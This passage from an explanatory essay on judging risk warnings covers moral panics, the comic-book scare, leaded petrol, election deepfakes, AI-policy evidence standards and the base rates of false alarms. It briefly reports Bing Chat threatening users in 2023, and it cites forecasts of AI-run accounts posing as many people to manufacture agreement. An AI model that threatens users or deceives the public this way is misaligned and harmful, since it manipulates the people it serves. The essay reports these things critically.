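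A cascade can also spread a true belief. Kuran and Sunstein list the civil rights struggle and the campaign against smoking among their examples, and they note that activists sometimes need a cascade to get attention for a serious problem. Some admirers of the idea leave this out. The technology investor Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls it the most important idea he has come across in 20 years, and introduces it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians frighten the public with mostly imaginary hobgoblins. When a belief has spread through a cascade, people's agreement is weak evidence for it, so whether the danger is real has to be settled separately.

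### Moral panic and the cycles of technology panic

"Moral panic" is an older term for the same kind of episode. The sociologist Stanley Cohen introduced it in 1972 in a book about the British reaction to the mods and rockers, two rival youth groups. In a moral panic, people come to see a person, group, thing or event as a threat to society's values. The media portray it in a stylised and stereotyped way, and editors, religious leaders and politicians condemn it and offer solutions. Eventually the threat fades from view or gets worse.

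Cohen's description doesn't specify how large the real threat is, but the word "panic" suggests that it is small. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, make this part of the definition, describing outrage that far exceeds the objective harm. The sociologist P. A. J. Waddington had objected to this assumption in *Mugging as a Moral Panic* (1986), a reply to Stuart Hall and colleagues, who had described British fears about mugging in the early 1970s as a moral panic. He argued that they had no standard for how much concern a given amount of mugging would justify, so they could not show that people were too worried. He thought the term was useful for polemic but not for analysis. He seems to be right that the label can't replace a measurement. Saying that people overreacted to Alar is reasonable only because there are estimates of the cancer risk to compare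 with the reaction.

Two accounts of recurring technology panics raise the same problem. The psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, begins with a paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben thinks that such episodes repeat in four stages:

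1. A new technology becomes popular and people blame it for some worrying change in society.
2. Politicians gain attention by speaking out, and leave it to scientists to find answers.
3. The scientists have no theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start again with the question of whether the new one harms children in general, which is too broad to answer well.
4. Before they have produced much that is useful, a newer technology arrives and attention moves on.

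*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, by Patrick Grady and Castro, also describes four stages: trusting beginnings, rising panic, deflating fears and moving on. Grady and Castro work for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that argues for light regulation of technology. They place generative AI in the stage of rising panic and urge policymakers to pause new rules aimed at it.

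The two cycles look alike but end for different reasons. In Orben's, people stop worrying because something newer has come along, and nobody may ever find out whether they were right. She expects harmful technologies to appear sooner or later, and wants governments to act earlier, on incomplete evidence, and correct their rules as they learn more. In Grady and Castro's cycle, people stop worrying because their fears turn out to be false. A technology that did serious harm could never complete it, so we can't use the cycle to judge whether generative AI is such a technology.

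Grady and Castro's cases all come from the creative industries: printed books, recorded sound and film. Some of the fears were absurd, such as a physician's suggestion in 1927 that the jazz age was causing tooth decay. Others had some basis. Grady and Castro call musicians' fears of losing work unfounded, but sound films put thousands of cinema musicians out of work. The American musicians' union stopped its members from making records in 1942 and gave way only in return for royalties. In *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from ITIF, their center's parent organisation, the hosts introduce the subject with talk of "fear mongers", but Orben's paper is mostly about how slow research is and contains little about bad faith.

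### The comic-book scare

The American campaign against comic books is one of Orben's examples, and historians can now check the evidence behind it. Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist who treated troubled children, argued in *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) that crime comics corrupted their readers. The historian Carol Tilley explains in Boing Boing (2013) that he counted Superman and stories in which cartoon animals hit each other as crime comics. He opposed outright censorship but wanted the government to restrict sales to younger children.

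Parents had something to object to in crime and horror comics, which any child could buy for ten cents. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) estimated that publishers were printing more than 30 million of them a month by the spring of 1954, many with brutal or sexually suggestive pictures.

Wertham's case that comic books caused crime rested largely on stories about individual delinquents who read them. But surveys at the time found that more than 90 percent of American children read comics. If comics had no effect, about 90 percent of delinquents would have been readers too. If comics doubled a child's risk of becoming delinquent, the figure would have been about 95 percent. Wertham could not have distinguished between these two possibilities using cases from one clinic.

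A Senate subcommittee held hearings on comic books in April and June 1954, and the caveats in its report had little effect on its conclusion. Its members wrote that they had no proposal for censorship, that they were not looking for "one cause" of delinquency, and that few studies of the subject existed. But they also wrote that it could "scarcely be questioned" that the mass media were a significant factor. They called for more research, and the Senate Judiciary Committee added that in the meantime everybody should demand higher standards from the industry.

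By then publishers had already adopted a code, in October 1954, for censoring their own comics. It sharply reduced crime and horror titles. According to History Matters, a history education website, the senators warned that "other ways and means" would be found to protect children if the code failed. DC Comics, the publisher of Superman, followed the code until 2011.

The Child Study Association of America had taken a more measured view of comics. The archivist Linnea Anderson writes that it tried to defend its earlier work as the panic grew, but eventually took a harder line on "bad comics". Meanwhile, the sociologist C. Wright Mills praised Wertham's book in the New York Times, and the National Education Association named it book of the year.

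Readers could not easily check Wertham's evidence, because he gave no citations and his papers stayed closed to nearly all researchers until 2010. Tilley published her findings from them in 2012, and the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* describes several of the cases. Wertham wrote that a 13-year-old boy who had sexually abused another boy was a special devotee of Batman. According to his notes, the boy preferred Superman and crime and war comics, and the other boy had previously assaulted him. Wertham also attributed quotations from a 15-year-old named Carlisle to five boys in the book, and left out Carlisle's remark that he had learned about robbery from films.

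Fredric Wertham blamed comics for the truancy of a 13-year-old called Dorothy without mentioning that she belonged to a gang, had run away from home and had a reading disability. He had never met her. Tilley's article concludes that he "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence", as quoted in SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric*.

Tilley also found that Wertham had reported some of his evidence accurately, and she doesn't hold him solely responsible for what happened to the industry. Teachers, judges and parents' groups had been campaigning against comics since the 1940s. Her findings undermine much of the best-known evidence that comics caused delinquency, but they don't prove that comics were harmless. The question remains roughly as open as it was when the senators called for research.

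### AI fakes and the elections of 2024

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, nearly 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. The report linked the risk to new AI tools and to elections in which close to three billion people were due to vote. Many journalists and politicians expected deepfakes (realistic AI-made video, images or audio of real people) to deceive voters on a large scale.

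People who warned about deepfakes in elections had striking cases to point to. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, and some journalists called it the first election swung by a deepfake, though nobody had measured the effect. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, said he had wanted to draw attention to the danger of AI. He said he spent $500 and got millions of dollars' worth of publicity and government action. Whatever his real motive, the role he described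 is close to what Kuran and Sunstein call an availability entrepreneur, a person who sets out to start a cascade of public alarm.

A team at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, identified only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024, and found no sign that they had changed the results. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during major elections that year. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, but the Turing team's independent count was also low.

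Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), reviewed every case in a database kept by *Wired* magazine. Half were not meant to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for instance, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that demand limits misinformation, since people who want to believe a false story are satisfied with a crude fake.

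These counts miss many private messages and phone calls, because journalists can only record the fakes they learn about. They also can't measure how many votes a fake changed. But if fakes had swamped the elections, they would have been easier to find, so the forecast was a false alarm about the scale and the method.

A different part of the warning has since gained support. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two presidential candidates in 2024. The chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect measured for video advertisements in the two previous elections. The chatbot that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards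 him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual helped much less. The most persuasive models packed their answers with factual claims, and those claims were more often false. So AI can spread political falsehoods without faking anybody's face or voice.

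But these volunteers had agreed to a conversation about politics, and most voters don't seek one out. Chen and colleagues (2025) included the cost of reaching people in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks of Large Language Model Chatbots to Democratic Societies*. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary campaigning was much easier to scale up. The chatbot's advantage is moderate, and it would grow if many people came to rely on chatbots for political information.

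Counting fakes is therefore a poor way to judge AI's influence on elections since 2024, including the American midterms of November 2026. A private conversation with a chatbot leaves no video for journalists to collect, so a campaign that used chatbots successfully could look much like one that didn't use them. Public anger about AI is also a poor measure of its influence. Luccioni and LaCroix describe opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues of the midterms, but that doesn't show whether chatbots changed anyone's vote.

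Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, warn that large numbers of AI-run accounts could join online communities and create a false impression of agreement. This is a forecast, and the forecasts for 2024 are a reason to be careful with it. But such accounts could be used to start a cascade on purpose. One program could pose as Ames, Barr and Cotton, and Douglas would think that three separate neighbours were worried.

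## How real dangers get dismissed

By the 1970s almost all the petrol sold in the world contained lead, which physicians had recognised as a poison since Roman times. Scientists warned against leaded petrol before it went on sale, and their main prediction, that it would slowly poison the public, was right. The American government did not order any reduction in lead until 1973. Some of those who wrote this history also fought against lead, but they quote letters and transcripts from the time, including the companies' own.

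### The warnings of the 1920s

Car engines of the early 1920s often "knocked" because the fuel ignited too soon. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon of petrol stopped the knocking. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) explains that they already knew of other additives, some of them technically better, but lead cost a penny a gallon. Thomas Midgley, who led the work, calculated in 1923 that the lead additive could earn about $36 million a year.

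In October 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger at street level on busy roads. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked GM about this, Midgley replied that the company had thought about it very seriously but admitted that "no actual experimental data has been taken". He expected the average street to have no detectable lead. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, treat his letter as typical of how companies vouch for safety without evidence. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923 under the name "Ethyl", and the label did not mention lead.

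In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, began to hallucinate and became violent. Five of them died within a week. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts 13 to 15 deaths at the three plants that made the additive, and Kovarik counts at least 19. A Standard Oil supervisor said the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Thomas Midgley, who developed the additive, poured it over his hands in front of reporters and blamed the workers for not following instructions. But engineers from DuPont, a partner in the business, had visited the plant a month earlier and found its precautions "grossly inadequate". New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline.

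Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, understood the larger danger. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech of April 1925 in which he predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. But he had also told newspapers that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause "gas poisoning and mania" among people along the street. The lead in petrol at the pump was far too dilute for that. His exaggeration probably helped the leaded petrol companies, because anybody could see that this was not happening to pedestrians.

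### Kehoe's rule

The companies suspended sales, and the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Their main expert was Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom GM had hired to investigate the deaths. He promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show "an actual hazard" to the public, but said they would not give up something so useful "on the basis of opinion". Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, describes how this demand for proof of harm became the working standard for lead for about four decades. The historian Alan Loeb named it the Kehoe rule.

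The rule put the burden of proof on the people giving the warning and let sales continue while they looked for proof, without requiring anyone to pay for the search. Loeb pointed out that the companies were safe either way, because they would be right if lead was harmless, and if it was harmful, proving it would take a long time.

M. de M. Touart, a doctor at the conference, wanted the opposite rule, that nobody could sell the petrol until someone had "conclusively shown that it is not poisonous". That standard is impossible to meet, as the lead industry's defenders were still pointing out in 1975. Kehoe's rule calls for action only when the probability of harm is close to 100 percent, while Touart's calls for it even when the probability is close to zero. Neither rule weighs the harm lead might do against the cost of doing without it.

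That comparison would have depended mostly on the alternatives. In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only material that would reduce engine knock. Three years earlier he had written that alcohol and benzene also did, and a government report printed a week before the Surgeon General's conference noted that two dozen countries routinely used alcohol blends. Alcohol had drawbacks, since Midgley had estimated that making it from farm waste would cost $2 a gallon, though the Ford Motor Company quoted 10 to 20 cents. The Surgeon General had planned to spend days on the alternatives, but the conference ended after less than seven hours without discussing them. When the physician Alice Hamilton told GM's research chief, Charles Kettering, that there were thousands of better things to put in petrol, he offered her twice her salary to name one. The public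 heard only that it had to choose between lead and giving up a great industrial advance.

### Missing evidence and scattered victims

Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued at the conference that 27 months of public use should have been enough to reveal any poisonings, and that none had appeared. Few people knew that he was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive.

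The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint a committee of experts. The committee had about seven months, studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. Suppose somebody thought it 50 percent likely that leaded petrol would slowly harm the public. A study this small and short would find no obvious poisoning perhaps 95 percent of the time if the petrol was harmless, and perhaps 90 percent of the time if it did slow harm. Finding no obvious poisoning should then have lowered the estimate from 50 percent to about 49.

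The committee wrote that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". But the Public Health Service let it lapse, accepting Kehoe's advice that the industry should pay for any further studies. Sales resumed that year, and press reports widely treated "no good grounds" as proof of safety.

For the next four decades the lead industry paid for nearly all the research, and Kehoe directed most of it. The industry also built his laboratory and paid nearly all his salary, and he was Ethyl's medical director. In his early work he compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with other men in the same plant, found lead in both groups and concluded that lead was a normal part of the body. Critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated, so he went to a farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead in the villagers too, but they cooked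 in and ate from pottery that contained lead, so he still had no unexposed group for comparison.

Kehoe believed that lead did no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, the level at which doctors could see symptoms. The average American child in 1976 had 13.7, so by his standard hardly any child was ill. When five men died in a week at one plant, it was front-page news around the world. But a child who was slightly slower at school because of lead looked like any other child, so parents had no reason to complain to Ethyl.

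The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes how American producers of beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons, hired public relations and "product defence" firms to dispute evidence that legal levels of exposure caused lung disease. When the evidence became too strong to deny, the producers found a new reason to delay a stricter limit. This practice, called manufacturing doubt, can be hard to distinguish from honest doubt because scientists are supposed to question each other's findings. One useful test is whether the doubters support studies that could prove them wrong. The lead companies asked for data, but when the US Bureau of Mines tested exhaust fumes on animals for GM, the contract let GM control what the bureau published and when.

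### How Patterson and Needleman broke the rule

The first serious challenge came from the geochemist Clair Patterson. He was using lead to measure the age of the Earth and kept finding it in his chemicals, in the air and in his own hair. He built an ultra-clean laboratory and measured lead in ancient mummies, deep-sea tuna and Greenland ice. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people had before industry. He argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones.

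A journal asked Kehoe to review the paper. He recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it, and called Patterson "woefully ignorant" and a "passionate supporter of a cause". By Patterson's account, people from Ethyl then offered him research money for favourable results. After he refused, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. In 1970 the National Research Council left him off its panel on airborne lead and made Kehoe a consultant.

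People dismissed the warnings about leaded petrol as emotional from the beginning. In November 1924 a New York Times editorial defended the fuel as "the scientific view of the matter, as opposed to the sentimental", and Frank Howard of Standard Oil later recalled the episode as "the hysteria". But Hamilton and Henderson were among the leading experts in their fields, and their reasoning was better than Midgley's. Some critics were certainly angry, and Hamilton called Kettering a murderer to his face, but their anger isn't evidence about whether lead is dangerous.

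Patterson had shown that people were exposed to lead, but he could only infer that it harmed them. In 1979 the psychiatrist and paediatrician Herbert Needleman supplied better evidence. He collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children, because teeth store lead for years after it has left the blood, and found that children with more lead in their teeth had IQs about 5 points lower. The industry called this difference small, but if IQ averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15, a 5-point fall for everyone doubles the share of children below 70, from 2.3 to 4.8 percent, and more than halves the share above 130. Children with more lead often live in poorer homes, so this kind of correlation can mislead, but later research has supported Needleman's finding. A pooled analysis of seven studies that followed children over time found that IQ was about 6 points lower at blood lead levels of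 10 micrograms per decilitre than at levels below 1.

Even so, some governments kept asking for proof. In the 1980s the British government asked a panel whether the evidence proved that lead was doing children obvious harm. The panel reported in 1988 that it could not call lead "definitely harmful" at ordinary urban levels, but that it would be prudent to keep reducing it. The second conclusion was more useful for deciding policy, and it did not require the proof the government had asked for.

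### The phase-out and the damage

Evidence about health was only one reason countries gave up leaded petrol. In 1970 GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl eight years earlier, announced that its new cars would have catalytic converters to clean their exhaust. Lead ruins the platinum in the converters, so these cars would need lead-free petrol. In December 1973 the EPA separately ordered refiners to cut lead in all petrol to protect health. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1976. It held that regulation under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm", which was nearly the opposite of Kehoe's rule.

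In Europe, exaggerated forecasts of forest death from acid rain helped remove a real poison, lead, from petrol. After a public campaign, Britain asked the European Commission in 1983 to allow lead-free petrol, and the first reaction was negative. But West Germans were worried that their forests were dying, and their government wanted catalytic converters, which need lead-free petrol, to reduce the pollution it blamed. It therefore backed the British proposal, and a European directive followed in 1985.

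According to Our World in Data, Japan became the first country to ban leaded petrol completely in 1986. When a United Nations campaign against it began in 2002, 117 countries were still using it. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) announced that Algeria had become the last country to stop selling it for cars, in July 2021.

The best estimates of the damage come from comparing people before and after lead use fell. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half, and average blood lead fell by 37 percent. By 2000 the average child's blood lead had fallen from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre to 2.0. Manufacturers had also stopped using lead in food cans and household paint, so petrol does not account for all of the fall. But in 1983 researchers in northern Italy used isotopes to trace the lead in people's bodies and showed that a substantial share of it came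 from petrol.

Economists then converted the fall in blood lead into IQ points and the IQ points into earnings. They estimated that American children gained 5 to 6 points on average, worth $100 billion to $300 billion for each year's births. With roughly 4 million births a year, that is $25,000 to $75,000 per child. The blood measurements are solid, but the dollar figures depend on how much an IQ point adds to earnings.

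The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) gives much larger global figures of 1.2 million premature deaths prevented and $2.45 trillion saved every year, but its announcement doesn't explain how they were calculated. UNEP also says that the end of leaded petrol in 2021 "will prevent" these deaths. That can't be right, because Algeria was the last country to sell it, and far fewer than 1.2 million Algerians die each year from all causes. The figures make sense only as a comparison with a world in which every country had kept using leaded petrol.

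### Exaggerated costs

Opponents of action on lead accused their critics of alarmism but raised alarms of their own about the cost. In December 1973, during the Arab oil embargo, the industry claimed in a full-page New York Times advertisement that removing lead from petrol would be like pouring a million barrels of oil a day down a manhole. The EPA's estimate was 30,000 barrels. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, recall testimony that as many as 50 refineries might not survive the rule. Only one refinery, a small and old one, supposedly closed because of it. Both men worked on the rule at the EPA, so they had a stake in its success, but a count of closed refineries is easy to check.

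Exaggerating the cost of a response can block it as effectively as denying the harm. If the EPA was right, the advertisement overstated the cost by a factor of 33. That would raise the probability of harm needed to justify acting from 2.5 percent to 83 percent. Someone who believed the advertisement could have accepted that lead was probably harming children and still opposed the rule.

The acid rain controls also turned out cheaper than forecast. But people remember both cases because the warnings were largely right and the policies worked, so they are a poor sample. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecast and actual costs for a broader sample of 28 regulations. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 of them and too low for only 3.

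For rules from the EPA and the American workplace safety agency, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution or risk removed were often accurate, and the wrong ones were too low about as often as too high. Total costs often came in below forecast because the rules had achieved less than planned. A rule that removes half as much pollution for half the money costs less than expected in total, but the same per unit. Unit costs were consistently overestimated only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which reward firms for finding cheaper methods. The acid rain programme was one of these. So it's reasonable to expect a rule's total cost to be lower than forecast, but not to assume that every industry complaint about cost is inflated.

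### How much evidence AI policy needs

Much of the argument over regulating AI is about who should bear the burden of proof. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments that demand strong evidence before acting will systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms, such as effects on society, are hard to measure in a laboratory. Others have no precedent, so a good safety record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. AI companies also produce or fund much of the research, as the lead industry did with research on lead.

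Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. A ban on releasing a certain kind of model is substantive, while a duty to register large models or report serious incidents is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 process rules, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. For leaded petrol, a ban would have been a substantive rule, and a duty to keep measuring lead in the public's blood would have been a process rule. Measuring would have cost little in 1926 and might have exposed the problem decades earlier.

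Their historical argument is weaker. They print quotations calling for more evidence, some about AI and others about tobacco and global warming, and invite readers to guess which is which. The similarity doesn't show that the calls for more evidence about AI are mistaken, since somebody who asked for more evidence about Alar in 1989 would have sounded the same and been right. The AI debate also differs from the one about lead in 1925, when everybody agreed that lead was a poison and argued about the dose. People who disagree about AI catastrophes often disagree about whether the harm could happen at all.

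One paper that Casper and colleagues criticize is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues complain that the paper did not disclose that five of the researchers had ties to AI companies. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it has a sound basis. Strict rules impose a heavier burden, so they need a higher probability of harm to justify them, and a mistaken rule can be hard to undo.

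Bommasani later helped write a fuller statement of this position, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, for the governor of California, who had recently vetoed an AI safety bill partly for lack of empirical evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, because the science of evaluating AI is too immature to supply the kind of trials used in medicine. They do not require anyone to have been harmed first. They concede that powerful AI could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm, that experts disagree about how likely this is, and that current evidence is limited. They therefore recommend policies that generate evidence, including more disclosure by developers, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

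These are mostly process rules, and several are on Casper and colleagues' list. Casper and colleagues concede that such rules bring paperwork and could lead to stricter regulation later, but they reply that stricter regulation would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers that it was needed. They call the burden of registering a model "practically negligible" without measuring it, though the biggest developers had already promised to take some of the more demanding measures voluntarily.

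The two groups still disagree about substantive rules, and neither says how probable a harm must be to justify one. A rule that costs $10 billion is a large commitment by most standards, but if it would avert half of a $1 trillion loss, it is worth having at any probability above 2 percent. Supporters of a high standard could reasonably ask for good evidence that the probability is 2 percent rather than 0.02 percent. If they insist that the harm be more likely than not, they require 25 times the probability that would justify the rule.

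## How often past alarms were right

Someone judging whether a harm has a probability of 2 percent or 0.02 percent can start with the record of earlier warnings. The base rate for a given kind of warning is the share that turned out true. Researchers' estimates of this rate differ enormously, mostly because they chose different cases and drew the line between true and false in different places.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

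Critics of the precautionary principle often say that it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. While preparing a 2001 volume on ignored warnings, the European Environment Agency asked industry representatives for examples of such regulation but received no suitable ones. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner reported a wider search in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation.

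Most of the cases came from a few books, mostly by critics of regulation. For 28 of the 88 cases, the researchers cite the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, whose list begins with a 1959 scare over cranberries. The council has accepted money from food and chemical companies.

The researchers applied the same strict test as for acid rain. They called a case a false positive only if regulators had acted and there was at least 67 percent confidence that the suspected risk was absent. Bans, warning labels and restrictions counted as action, but decisions to do more research did not. For evidence, they looked first to international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then to national agencies, and then to journals. When expert bodies disagreed, the researchers usually refused to call the case a false positive.

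They sorted the cases into six groups. The full list that Hansen and Tickner printed in 2013 gives these totals:

| Group | What puts a case there | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved ("the jury is still out") | Scientists are unsure about the hazard or the exposure | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | There is a hazard, and people or nature come into contact with it | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
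| Unregulated alarm | Somebody raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics looked at one harm and ignored others | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | Regulators acted, and the risk was very probably absent | 4 | Saccharin |

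The best known of the four false positives is the 1976 vaccination programme against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a blight to destroy much of the harvest again. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed. In 1977 the American government required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that had caused bladder cancer in rats, apparently by a mechanism that doesn't operate in people. In the last case, American regulators were slow to allow the use of radiation to kill germs in food. Hansen and Tickner count this as a false positive only for the health of consumers, because they could not rule out risks to workers.

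They also think that the decisions on saccharin and swine flu were defensible on the evidence of the time.

### What the count depends on

Hansen and colleagues concluded that worries about false positives are not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle. But their count of four false positives in 88 cases depends heavily on how they defined the groups.

The rule that regulators must have acted removes 11 cases, including some of the clearest false alarms. One is Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Its manufacturer stopped selling it in 1983 after a wave of lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects, and the American government approved the same combination of ingredients again thirty years later. The MMR scare led British parents to refuse a vaccine that health agencies were still recommending. The Scientific Alliance, a British group hostile to the agency's report,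 correctly objects on the Cambridge Network website that alarms like these can do serious harm without any regulation. But it wrongly says that the researchers left the MMR question open, when they cite several large studies that found no link with autism. Not all 11 alarms were false, because they include the one about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that gave many women serious pelvic infections.

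The 67 percent rule puts doubtful cases in the unresolved group, which is the largest. A warning that is 60 percent likely to be right or 60 percent likely to be wrong counts as unresolved. A ban can also keep a case unresolved, because people stop using the product and researchers lose the best way to find out whether it was safe. Saccharin stayed on sale with a warning label, and scientists tested it until they were fairly sure it was safe. Missed threats are easier to confirm, because the victims eventually turn up in hospital records.

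The test for a real risk is much looser. It requires a hazard and some exposure to it, but no set level of confidence or minimum size of harm. Cox (2007) argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that such criteria can label even nonexistent risks as real. He gave examples in which the researchers treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Their list of real risks includes Love Canal, where the evidence of harm is weak, and monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators regard as safe for most people. It also includes acid rain, though popular forecasts of damage to forests were far too high. The 28 real risks therefore cannot all be counted as accurate warnings.

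However, the researchers took their cases mainly from people who were trying to find false alarms, and many of these examples held up poorly. This is striking even if one suspects the agency of favouring precaution, as its reports openly do. Of the 28 cases from the American Council on Science and Health, Hansen and Tickner accepted two as false positives, judged six to be real risks and considered nine unresolved.

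The share of false alarms can be recalculated from the same list under other rules.

| Rule | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The published definition | 4 of 88 | 5% |
| Compare false positives with real risks only | 4 of 32 | 13% |
| Count unregulated alarms as false too | 15 of 88 | 17% |
| Compare those 15 with real risks only | 15 of 43 | 35% |
| Count unregulated and unresolved cases as false | 47 of 88 | 53% |

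The 35 percent figure is probably closest to what most people mean by a false alarm, since they care whether the danger was real, not whether an agency issued a rule. It is a little too high because of cases like the Dalkon Shield, and a little too low if Cox is right about the real risks.

The review measures fairly well how far to trust a claim that a past alarm was false. Even on a generous reading of the critics' case, a good part of their list doesn't belong on it. None of these figures is the base rate for warnings in general, because the critics had no reason to list warnings that nobody disputes, such as those about tobacco, and they left out many brief scares that were soon forgotten.

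### Mazur's 31 health warnings

Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, started from warnings instead of complaints about warnings. He used 30 to 50 years of hindsight to judge 31 health alarms from 1948 to 1971, about subjects such as fluoridated water, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. Edward Lawless had collected the cases for a book published in 1977. Mazur found 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources*, the magazine of the institute that published Mazur's book.

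Of Mazur's 31 cases, 42 percent were false alarms, about nine times the published share in the 88-case review. Some of the gap comes from different verdicts on the same events. The 1959 cranberry scare, for example, concerned a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats. Resources calls it a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner put it among the unresolved cases. Even if Mazur's cases were a random sample, there are so few that the true share of alarms that were right could be anywhere from about 40 to 75 percent.

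Mazur then looked for features, visible from the start, that separated the true warnings from the false ones. The source mattered most. Warnings that reached the press through ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own rather than when the news was already full of other health threats. Those that journalists or campaigners had pushed hard were as likely to be true as those that got routine coverage.

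An invented split of his cases illustrates how much a warning's source should change one's mind. Suppose 16 of the 31 warnings came from ordinary scientific work, and 13 of those were true, compared with 5 of the other 15. A scientific source would then be about three times as common among true warnings as among false ones. If a kind of warning is right 10 percent of the time, a scientific source would raise the probability that it is right to about 26 percent. That could justify a cheap precaution, but most warnings of that kind with a scientific source would still be wrong.

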